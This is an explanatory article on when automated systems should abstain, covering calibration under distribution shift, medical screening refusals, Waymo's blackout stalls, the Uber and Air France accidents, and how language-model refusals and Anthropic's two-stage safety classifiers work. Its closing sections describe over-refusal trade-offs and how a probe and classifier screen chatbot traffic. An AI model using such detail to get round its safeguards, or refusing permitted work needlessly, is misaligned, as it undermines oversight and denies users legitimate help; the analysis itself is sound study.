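At a prevalence of 5%, a system that acts on every score of 95% or more would be wrong in half of the cases scored at 95%, instead of one in 20. To bring the error rate at the threshold back to one in 20, the threshold would have to rise to 99.7% on the old scale.

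A rise in prevalence has the opposite effect and can cause missed refusals. Alexandari and colleagues describe a classifier for a disease that affects 0.01% of people. For months it flags 0.01% of patients, but during an outbreak it flags 1%. Staff cannot tell from the flag rate whether prevalence is 1% or higher, or which diagnoses to trust. If prevalence has reached 1%, then by the formula a patient with a score of 1% now has about a 50% chance of being ill. A clinic that refers patients to a doctor only when the score is above 5% would clear that patient.

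A change in prevalence can alter the order of patients by confidence, even though their order by probability of illness stays the same. For a yes-or-no question, confidence is the probability of the likelier answer. Suppose that at 50% prevalence, one patient has an 80% chance of being ill and another has a 30% chance. The system is 80% confident that the first is ill and 70% confident that the second is healthy. If prevalence falls to 20%, the corrected chances of illness are 50% and about 10%, so the system should now be more confident about the second patient than about the first. The probabilities need correcting before anyone chooses a new threshold, because a threshold on the old confidence scores would keep the two patients in the wrong order.

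A confidence threshold can work poorly for a rare condition even before prevalence changes. Alexandari and colleagues point out that such a rule abstains on probabilities near 50%. If one patient in ten is ill, a calibrated model with no information about a patient gives a 10% probability of illness, which a confidence rule would treat as a 90% certain answer. They also warn that people adjust for prevalence unreliably, citing experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. A doctor who reviews the referred cases may therefore repeat the system's mistake.

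With more than two possible answers, each answer needs its own correction factor, equal to its new share of cases divided by its old share. Santillana (2026) proves in *VX-One* that temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's scores with a single number, cannot in general make this correction. The formula fails when a new kind of case appears, such as a disease absent from the tuning data, because the old share is zero and the factor can't be calculated.

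### The ranking breaks

Both repairs so far rely on the score still helping to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If wrong answers now score as high as right ones, no cut-off separates them. Kamath, Jia and Liang showed in 2020 that a question-answering model could be overconfident on questions from unfamiliar domains, which made its probabilities a poor guide to when it should abstain.

Rabanser and Papernot define the *selective-classification gap* as how far a system's accuracy falls below what perfect ranking would give at the same coverage. For the cheque program at 80% coverage, the gap is 12.5 percentage points. Averaging the gap over every level of coverage gives one number for the whole curve, and lower is better.

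They prove an upper limit on the gap, which is the sum of five terms:

- noise in the cases themselves, such as a smudged digit;
- the limits of the model, which may be too simple to learn some kinds of handwriting;
- ranking error, the accuracy lost because the score picks the wrong cases to accept;
- chance in a finite sample, which halves when the sample is four times as large;
- practical faults, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift.

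The sum is only an upper limit, so we cannot use it to attribute each error to a single source. The terms also overlap, since a larger model often both makes fewer mistakes and ranks its answers better.

Some of the terms are easy to see in experiments. Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3, a Google language model, on a large multiple-choice exam. The version with 4 billion parameters had an average gap of 0.107, compared with 0.082 for the version with 12 billion. The smaller model's gap was 0.018 on the quarter of questions that the researchers classed as easiest and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Engineers can reduce a model's limits by building a better one, but changing the model or the threshold can't remove ambiguity from a question.

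### Why temperature scaling does not repair the ranking

Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct overconfidence. It divides a network's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature lowers the network's confidence in its top answer. When there are only two possible answers, changing the temperature never changes how cases rank by confidence.

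With three or more possible answers, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one input has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the network is 57.6% confident about the first input and 51.2% confident about the second. At a temperature of 3, the figures are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second input ranks higher. The order changes because the second input's two lower outputs are at different distances from its top one, so their probabilities rise relative to the top answer's at different rates. Such swaps require finely balanced outputs, so temperature scaling seldom improves the ranking much.

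Rabanser measured the effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, comparing four scores on three networks. The first two scores were MaxProb and the same probability after temperature scaling. The third came from self-adaptive training, which relabels uncertain examples while the network learns, and the fourth came from an ensemble, which averages five separately trained networks. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

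| Network | Score | Calibration error | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | MaxProb | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | MaxProb | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.026 | 0.026 |
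| WideResNet-50 | MaxProb | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| | Self-adaptive training | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| | Ensemble of five | 0.030 | 0.026 |

Temperature scaling removed almost all of the small network's calibration error but left its gap nearly unchanged. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter, because the five networks disagree about some inputs and averaging their answers changes the order. The ensemble needs five times as much training and computation as a single network.

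### Corrupted photographs and another hospital's slides

Rabanser also measured the gap when the data change. One experiment used CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, and a standard corrupted version of its test photographs. There are 15 types of corruption, including blur, snow, fog, image noise and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The average gap was 0.004 on the clean photographs and 0.106 at the highest severity.

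The gap also widened in an experiment on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue-slide images for detecting cancer, where the test slides came from a different hospital system than the training slides. Rabanser concludes that under such shifts, abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs and the classifiers make errors with high confidence.

Part of this increase may be arithmetic, because the gap can grow when accuracy falls even if the score is as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. A model that makes more mistakes has more chances to rank them badly. If a model with overall accuracy *a* gave its answers random scores, its average gap would be *a* × ln(1/*a*), which is about 0.05 for a model that is right 95% of the time and 0.31 for one that is right 60% of the time.

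Cattelan and Silva, in *On selective classification under distribution shift*, found evidence for this more optimistic reading. They tested 84 classifiers already trained on ImageNet. Many had confidence scores that ranked their answers badly even on familiar data. They fixed this by dividing each classifier's raw outputs by a measure of their overall size and using the largest result as the score. After this correction, a classifier's performance with abstention depended almost entirely on its accuracy.

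When Cattelan and Silva changed the test data, performance with abstention declined only slightly, and the drop in accuracy explained the decline. The classifiers' confidence scores mostly continued to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. A fixed threshold is still unsafe because a less accurate model can make more errors above the same cut-off, but engineers can use the same scores with a stricter threshold.

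### An attack detector with no portable threshold

Santillana reports a case in which even a very strict threshold did not help. VX-One, a small neural network, classifies each record of computer-network traffic as normal or as one of several families of attack. It abstains if its highest probability is below a threshold, which Santillana initially set at 0.5.

To see how the network handled unfamiliar attacks, Santillana removed one family from the training data, trained the network, and then tested it on the missing family. The correct response was to abstain, since the right answer was no longer among the options. The experiment covered nine attack families in a public dataset called UNSW-NB15 and seven in another called CIC-IDS2017. Santillana then tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.99 on the results:

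| Average share of unfamiliar attacks on which the network abstained | UNSW-NB15 | CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 37.5% | almost 0% |
| Threshold of 0.99 | 97.3% | 17.8% |

On UNSW-NB15, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 cut the share of unfamiliar attacks that the network assigned to the wrong attack family from 55% to under 1%. On CIC-IDS2017, none of the thresholds worked well because the network was too confident. It classed about 94% of the unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic, and its median confidence was at least 0.999 for five of the seven families. Using the difference between the two highest probabilities instead of the highest one did not help, because that difference was also close to 1.

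Port scans show why the score failed. In a port scan, an attacker probes many entry points on a network to find an open one. When Santillana left port scans out of training, VX-One's separate estimate of whether a record was an attack had an AUC of 0.43 on them, worse than chance. Each record describes a single connection, and one probe looks like an ordinary connection. The pattern is visible only across many records, so the input lacked the information needed to recognize a scan.

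The UNSW-NB15 result is less reassuring than it looks because the threshold test measured abstention only on unfamiliar attacks. It does not show how much familiar traffic a threshold of 0.99 would send for review. A single independent researcher did the work, using public benchmarks. One CIC-IDS2017 family had only one test record and another had five, and most of the tests on missing families used a single training run. The work is good evidence that a threshold can fail to transfer between two datasets, but weaker evidence about how often this happens in working security systems.

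Santillana also tested the effect of change over time by training on some days of CIC-IDS2017 and testing on a later one. When training and test records came from the same days, the network separated attacks from normal traffic almost perfectly. On the later day, its AUC averaged 0.73 over three training runs, and its calibration error rose from about 0.04 on same-day data to about 0.40. In one run, the network had to flag 57% of normal traffic to catch 95% of the attacks. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, had to flag all normal traffic to catch 95%.

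On that day, the mix of traffic was different, the scores were badly calibrated, and port scans appeared for the first time. Recalibrating the scores with data from earlier days barely reduced the calibration error.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Abstaining on inputs that are unlike the training data catches some changes, such as a broken sensor, but distance from familiar data is an unreliable sign of error. Saeed and colleagues deliberately left it out of the score that their system uses to predict mistakes. They found that some unfamiliar inputs were easy, so a rule based on distance would refuse them unnecessarily. They also found that some knowledge questions resembled the familiar data but received wrong answers with high confidence, and the rule would accept those answers.

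Santillana's results are similar. One comparison method, which measured how far each record was from normal traffic, detected unfamiliar attack families with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.87 on UNSW-NB15. On CIC-IDS2017 its AUCs ranged from 0.00 to 0.57, so for some families it scored the attacks as closer to normal than the normal traffic.

### When does a stricter threshold improve accuracy?

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which raising a threshold never makes the accepted cases less accurate. For any two thresholds, the cases that score between them must be no more accurate, on average, than the cases that score above the higher one.

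Raising the threshold removes the band of cases between the old and new thresholds. Accuracy at the old threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy in that band and the accuracy above it, so raising the threshold increases accuracy if the band is less accurate than the remaining cases and lowers it if the band is more accurate. Doku calls a band that is more accurate than the cases above it an *inversion zone*.

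In the cheque example, only one cheque scored between 0.60 and 0.70, and the program read it correctly. With ten cheques in total, this could easily be chance, so a real check needs many cases in each score band.

A stricter condition is that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. If this holds, there are no inversion zones. Engineers can look for violations of either condition on labelled cases by measuring the correlation between confidence and correctness, and by comparing accuracy across confidence bands.

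Doku acknowledges that the conditions are simple and puts more weight on the experiments. One used 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records, and a program that assigned each stay to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose with each of five confidence bands, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest. But only 8% of stays had a confidence above 0.6, and the program was 86% accurate on those, so a threshold can satisfy both conditions and still leave most stays for people to assign.

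An inversion can also come from a badly designed score. In an experiment on online advertising data from the company Criteo, Doku first predicted purchases with a score that combined several facts about each browsing session using hand-chosen weights. Sessions in the low-confidence group led to a purchase more often than those in the middle group, 9.3% against 6.9%. When a statistical model learned the weights from data, using the same type of information, the inversion disappeared, and the purchase rates were 4.8%, 7.6% and 14.5% for the low, middle and high groups.

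Changes over time were harder to handle. Doku trained a system to predict film ratings from MovieLens, a public dataset of 100,000 ratings, and used the number of past ratings as a measure of confidence. In one test the users were new, so confidence depended on how many ratings each film had. In another, the system learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, and confidence depended on the number of ratings for both the user and the film. The table gives the typical size of the error, in rating points, after the system abstained on its least confident predictions:

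| Share of predictions refused | New users | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

Each additional refusal helped for new users, but for later ratings, refusing more than 10% of predictions made the remaining ones worse. At 25%, the system did worse than with no abstention. Its error on later ratings rose in three of the five steps, as often as when it refused predictions at random. The differences were small, at most a few hundredths of a rating point.

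Doku attributes this result to the different kinds of uncertainty in the two tests. With new users, the system lacks data, and a count of past ratings shows where data are scarce. With later ratings, people's tastes may have changed, and a long history of old ratings gives little indication of whether they have. A score that detects one cause of error well can therefore be useless for detecting another.

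Disagreement among five separately trained models worked better. Refusing the 25% of later predictions with the most disagreement reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, although the error rose slightly at one point as more predictions were refused. Doku trained a classifier to predict unusually large errors, but under the same change its AUC fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.62 on later ratings.

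Doku recommends checking both conditions on held-out data before using a threshold. But if the held-out cases come from the same period as the training data, the check cannot reveal a ranking that will fail later. Engineers may catch the problem before deployment if they test on cases from a later period, as in the MovieLens experiment.

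## When is refusing to answer or act itself harmful?

In the cheque example, a clerk is always free to check a doubtful reading, so each abstention costs £1. If the clerk worked only one day a week, and each delayed cheque cost the customer an average of £10 in late fees, abstaining would cost £11. With a misreading still costing £50, Chow's threshold would fall from 0.98 to 1 − 11/50 = 0.78. The program should then book a reading that is 90% certain, because the expected loss is £5, less than the £11 cost of abstaining. If abstaining cost £50 or more, the program should never abstain.

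An abstention is safe only if a fallback is available, acts quickly enough and does better than the system would have. Whoever takes over must also know that the system has abstained. Any of these conditions can fail even if the model and its threshold stay the same. The consequences depend on the setting. A chatbot that passes a request to a weaker model may return a worse answer, but a car that stops in a junction immediately creates a new danger.

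### Photographs that a screening program cannot read

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment prevents much of the blindness it causes. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye checks. Clinics without an eye specialist can offer these checks by using programs that grade photographs of the retina.

One such program, IDx-DR, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its input-quality gate checks whether four photographs, two of each eye, show the right area and have adequate focus, colour and exposure. If they do not, the program reports insufficient image quality and gives no diagnosis.

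Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR in ten primary care offices, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Of the 852 patients whose eyes experts had also graded, 819 (96.1%) received a result. About 65% of patients needed only one set of photographs, and the rest needed one to five retries. Staff gave 24% of patients drops to widen their pupils, which the program recommends after repeated failures.

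In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the same program on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. Staff used no eye drops and could not retake photographs that the program rejected. The program rejected the photographs of 228 patients (26.1%), and staff could not photograph another 92 (10.5%). The other 63.4% got a result, close to the 65% who needed only one attempt in the pivotal trial. Retakes and eye drops probably explain much of the difference between the two studies in the overall share of patients who got a result, although the patients also differed.

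A third study, from Temple University in Philadelphia, counted photographs instead of patients. Its percentages are not comparable with the other two studies' figures, because a patient can have one bad photograph and still get a result after a retake. The Hospitalist reported that 42.5% of photographs from nine primary care sites were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from two eye clinics. The eye clinics used a photographer trained in this work, while primary care used medical assistants, some of whose pictures showed an eyelid or the curtains.

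| Study | Conditions | Without a result |
|---|---|---|
| Abràmoff and colleagues | Primary care; retakes and eye drops allowed | 3.9% of patients |
| Hunfeld and colleagues | Diabetes hospital; no retakes or eye drops | 26.1% of patients, plus 10.5% whom staff could not photograph |
| Temple University, as reported by The Hospitalist | Primary care | 42.5% of photographs |
| | Eye clinics | 14.5% of photographs |

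The user's practice also affects the refusal rate. In Karlsburg, the program rejected 46.9% of a medical student's cases on the student's first day and none on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, the rate was 18.8%. A clinic that screens only a few patients a month might never get past the high early rate.

### Was the program right to refuse?

One defence of the quality gate is that a blurred or dark photograph may hide signs of disease, so the program is right not to diagnose from it. The evidence mostly supports this. When ophthalmologists graded the Karlsburg photographs, they could read only about one in six of the cases the program had refused. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* compared IDx-DR with three ophthalmologists. The program did not grade 81 patients whom at least one of the doctors graded, but at least one other doctor also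 declined to grade each of them.

It is also unsafe to assume that a patient with an unreadable photograph is healthy. In the pivotal trial, 10 of the 33 refused patients (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24% of those who received a result. With only 33 patients, that difference could be chance. In Karlsburg, staff could not photograph 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, more than three times the overall rate. Small pupils and cataracts also made photographs harder to take or read, and both become more common with age.

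Results from larger screening programmes are more reassuring. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* followed 799 patients in a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives who had unreadable photographs and then had a full eye examination within a year. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them than among other patients. However, the study group excludes patients who never returned for the examination.

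*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports the next screening results of 3,567 people whose first screening photographs were unreadable. Of these people, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had unreadable photographs again. Scotland's fallback is a slit-lamp examination, in which a clinician looks into the eye through a microscope. A programme without a fallback could leave some of these people without a result year after year.

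### What rejection meant in Thai clinics

A correct refusal can still harm a patient if the next step is slow or hard to reach. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied a Google program for detecting retinopathy at 11 clinics in Thailand. Before the program was introduced, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, who usually replied within one to two weeks. The program could give a result during the visit.

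The program rejected more than a fifth of the eye images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program had been trained on high-quality scans. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

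Slow internet connections added to the delay. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reported that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. while the clinic screened only ten people in two hours.

The study had automatically referred every patient whose image was ungradable. The researchers changed this fallback so that eye specialists reviewed each such image together with the patient's medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients an unnecessary trip. The specialists had information that the program lacked, so they could sometimes reach a decision without a better photograph.

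Another option is to try again before the patient leaves. A study summarized by the American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO, 2023) reviewed 1,052 patients at a primary care facility. Staff there used eye drops whenever the first photographs were ungradable, and people re-read all the images.

Suppose a clinic refers 100 patients whose photographs are unreadable, and 30 of them have retinopathy, about the same share as in the pivotal trial. The clinic would be asking 70 people without retinopathy to make the trip, but if 60% of the patients attend, doctors would find 18 of the 30 cases.

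Now suppose the clinic uses eye drops and gets readable photographs from 80 of the 100 patients, including 24 of the 30 with retinopathy. At the accuracy measured in the trial, the program would flag about 21 of those 24 patients and 5 of the 56 healthy ones. The clinic would refer these 26 and the 20 whose photographs were still unreadable, so it would ask 19 healthy people to travel instead of 70. At 60% attendance, doctors would find 16 cases, two fewer than before. If the shorter list helped the clinic raise attendance to 67%, they would find 18 again.

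*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later Thai study, analysed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, with retina specialists checking every image as a safety measure. The program caught 91.4% of the patients with vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both gave false alarms to similarly few patients without it. These results are good evidence that the program can diagnose well in ordinary clinics. The study provides less evidence about the harm refusals cause, because it excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph and combined referrals for disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images into one figure, 31.5% of patients.

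In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on that study, Yuan and Lee (2022) point out that a referral helps only if specialist care is available, which it may not be in a low- or middle-income country. They also write that the program's supposed advantage, judging ungradable images more objectively than hurried staff do, is "implied but unproven".

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

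Refusals at the Thai clinics were steady, but a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a sudden burst of them. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for an answer before proceeding.

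Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published in the days after the outage, states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But the outage caused a spike in the cars' requests for confirmation, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment", and they had worked in smaller outages.

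Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals during the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or return them to its depots.

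The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to continue without outside help. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so it overstates the effect of the confirmation rule, and dividing it by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

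Waymo and the city described the consequences differently. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative at a regulator's conference in January acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles, but withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. Three weeks later, the company disclosed the number of stops in its filing and reported two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car themselves.

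At a city hearing in March, officials said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That figure is consistent with the remaining 4% of the 1,593 stops. A deputy fire chief described a car that drove into an emergency scene, where a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with it.

### How a backlog builds up

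A queue can turn a rule that has worked for hours into a serious problem within minutes. Take an invented fleet of several thousand cars whose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute. On a normal day, fewer than 80 arrive each minute and the staff keep up. Then a blackout raises the number to 200 a minute:

1. The backlog grows by 200 − 80 = 120 requests a minute.
2. After ten minutes, 1,200 cars are waiting.
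3. The last car in the queue will wait 1,200/80 = 15 minutes.

If new requests then drop to 40 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 40 a minute and takes another 30 minutes to clear, so ten minutes of heavy demand cause 40 minutes of delays.

With twice the staff, the backlog after ten minutes would fall to 400 cars and the longest wait to two and a half minutes. If the rule were changed instead so that the cars asked for confirmation only 40% as often, 80 requests would arrive each minute, and the original staff could keep up.

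A car that asks for help normally gets an answer in seconds, but once a queue forms, each new request also delays every car behind it. A threshold tuned on isolated cases does not account for this delay. The same problem could affect the company in the earlier example, which can review 800 of its 10,000 daily requests. If a change in the data made its system abstain on 30% of requests instead of 8%, 3,000 cases a day would need review.

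Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to involve a software failure in the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow rapidly, and noted that some of the cars were blocking one another. The order of the answers matters in that situation, because cars that are answered first still cannot move if the car at the front is last in the queue.

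Smith also objects to treating a stop in a traffic lane as a safe fallback. Under the industry's usual classification, a "level 4" car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, while a "level 3" car can rely on a person to take over. Smith argues that a car may belong in level 3 if it pauses in a lane to wait for remote help where a human driver would not.

Remote help also depends on a phone network. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, not lost connections, but an earthquake could cause both problems at once.

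### What changed after the blackout

Waymo kept its general rule for dark signals but changed when its cars ask for confirmation. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there abstain less often because they do not need to contact remote staff at dark signals. An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can start dealing with a backlog earlier. Skipping the confirmation removes a safety check, so whether the cars are safer overall depends on how often remote staff had been preventing mistakes.

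California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. When local officials close off an emergency zone, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilized, and the state sets standards for remote staff. Because the 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency workers, it would not by itself have shortened the queue of requests from the cars.

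When Waymo applied to expand its service, San Diego's public transport agency cited the San Francisco blackout and protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission rejected the protest in August because its staff could only assess whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). The DMV is responsible for road safety, and the commission is considering wider policy in a separate proceeding. Commission staff asked Waymo how it protects passengers during major disruptions, and approved the expansion after receiving the answer.

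Waymo's cars have had trouble in other unusual conditions since then. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for tighter rules during emergencies and major events after gridlock involving the cars during the Fourth of July celebrations. In November, the company paused its San Francisco service when several cars could not get through flooded streets and held up traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Marking a region as blacked out helps at dark traffic signals, but floods and crowds need separate fallbacks.

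### Uber's one-second delay before braking

Waymo's cars waited for a person who was too busy to answer. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had delayed braking for one second, and the person meant to take over was not watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published the findings of its investigation in 2019.

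The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path correctly. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

At that point, a hand-set rule that Uber called "action suppression" took effect. The software withheld hard braking for one second, or until the safety driver took control, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added the delay because its software produced false alarms, and braking hard for a hazard that isn't there can cause a crash. The rule reduced unnecessary braking but also delayed hard braking in every real emergency.

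The fallback was the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. The software sounded an alert only after the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Even an attentive driver could not have reacted to the alert in that time.

The car would have hit Herzberg even without the delay. It was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres away from her when the delay began, and it needed about 26 metres to stop at the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared. If the brakes had reached that level immediately, the car would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. But when full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to slow the car gently and alert the driver rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact.

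The investigators named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber removed action suppression after the crash.

### The stall warning on Air France 447

In an older accident, a warning system went silent when its input looked unreliable. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

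Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls then raised the nose until the aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The stall warning depended on sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which need enough airflow to be reliable. The aircraft's computers therefore treated the angle as invalid whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots. This input-quality gate helped prevent false warnings. But when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling fast.

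The rule then made the warning misleading. When the pilot lowered the nose, which is how to recover from a stall, the measured speed rose above 60 knots and the warning started again. A pilot judging by the sound could conclude that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

The crew could take the stall warning's silence to mean either that the aircraft was not stalled or that the computers had no valid reading. IDx-DR's quality gate avoids this ambiguity by reporting when a photograph is unreadable, so staff do not mistake the missing result for a healthy one.

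The silence was only one part of the accident. The crew had not recovered from the stall during the 54 seconds while the warning sounded, and the BEA also identified problems with training and the information on the pilots' displays. It recommended that Europe's aviation safety regulator review how stall warnings work when measured speeds are very low.

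## How do refusal thresholds work in language models?

When a chatbot declines a request, the user often cannot tell which part of the system caused the refusal. Training may have taught the model to decline requests of that kind. A separate classifier may have scored the request as dangerous and stopped the model from answering. Or the reply may have contained a word on a blocklist.

A trained refusal has no number that engineers can look up or adjust. Developers write policies, collect examples of good and bad replies, and train the model until it declines what they want it to decline. They find the resulting boundary by testing. (Training can also make a model admit that it does not know an answer, which is a separate skill.) Classifiers and lists leave more of the decision to people:

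| | Trained refusal | Separate classifier | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training produces | The decision to refuse | The score | Nothing |
| What people set | Policies, training examples, written instructions | Scope, cut-off, fallback | Every entry |
| How developers change it | Retrain the model or rewrite the instructions | Move the cut-off or retrain the classifier | Edit the list |

Anthropic's API returns the same stop reason, "refusal", whether the model declined or a classifier blocked it, as Bricken, Murag and Grace explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (2026). A second field can name the classifier responsible, but it is sometimes empty.

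### Written instructions move a trained boundary

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports figures for trained refusals alone, because the company ran these tests with its extra classifiers off. The tests used one set of harmful requests and one set of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, each covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model through the API with no added instructions, and again as it runs on claude.ai, where the company places a *system prompt* (standing instructions) before the user's messages.

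| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: API | On claude.ai | Acceptable requests refused: API | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

On the website, Fable 5.1's failures on harmful requests fell from 5.3% to 0.5%, and its false refusals rose from none to 0.34%. The other three models moved in the same directions. A paragraph of instructions can therefore reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other, much as moving a cut-off does, although nobody can calculate the size of the effect in advance. The rise in false refusals looks small in this table, but acceptable requests far outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use, so even a small rise can mean many more mistakes.

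Some refusals are partial. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described in detail how to make the injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such tests conservatively and flagged many such replies for their procedural detail, even when the replies discouraged drug use. A needle-exchange charity might not have flagged them, so the 5.3% depends on the grader's policy as well as on the model.

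### How the Fable classifiers work

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has extra classifiers for dangerous subjects, while Claude Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted organizations. When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's outputs to train a competing one).

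People define the scope of each classifier in prose. For biology, Anthropic writes what it calls a constitution, a set of rules for which content to allow and which to block. Staff develop training examples from these rules, and the classifier learns from the examples how to score content. A mistake in the rules therefore leads to mistakes in the scores, and moving the cut-off will not correct them.

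For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 filters requests in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and picks out anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A language model trained as a classifier examines what the probe has picked out. Its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

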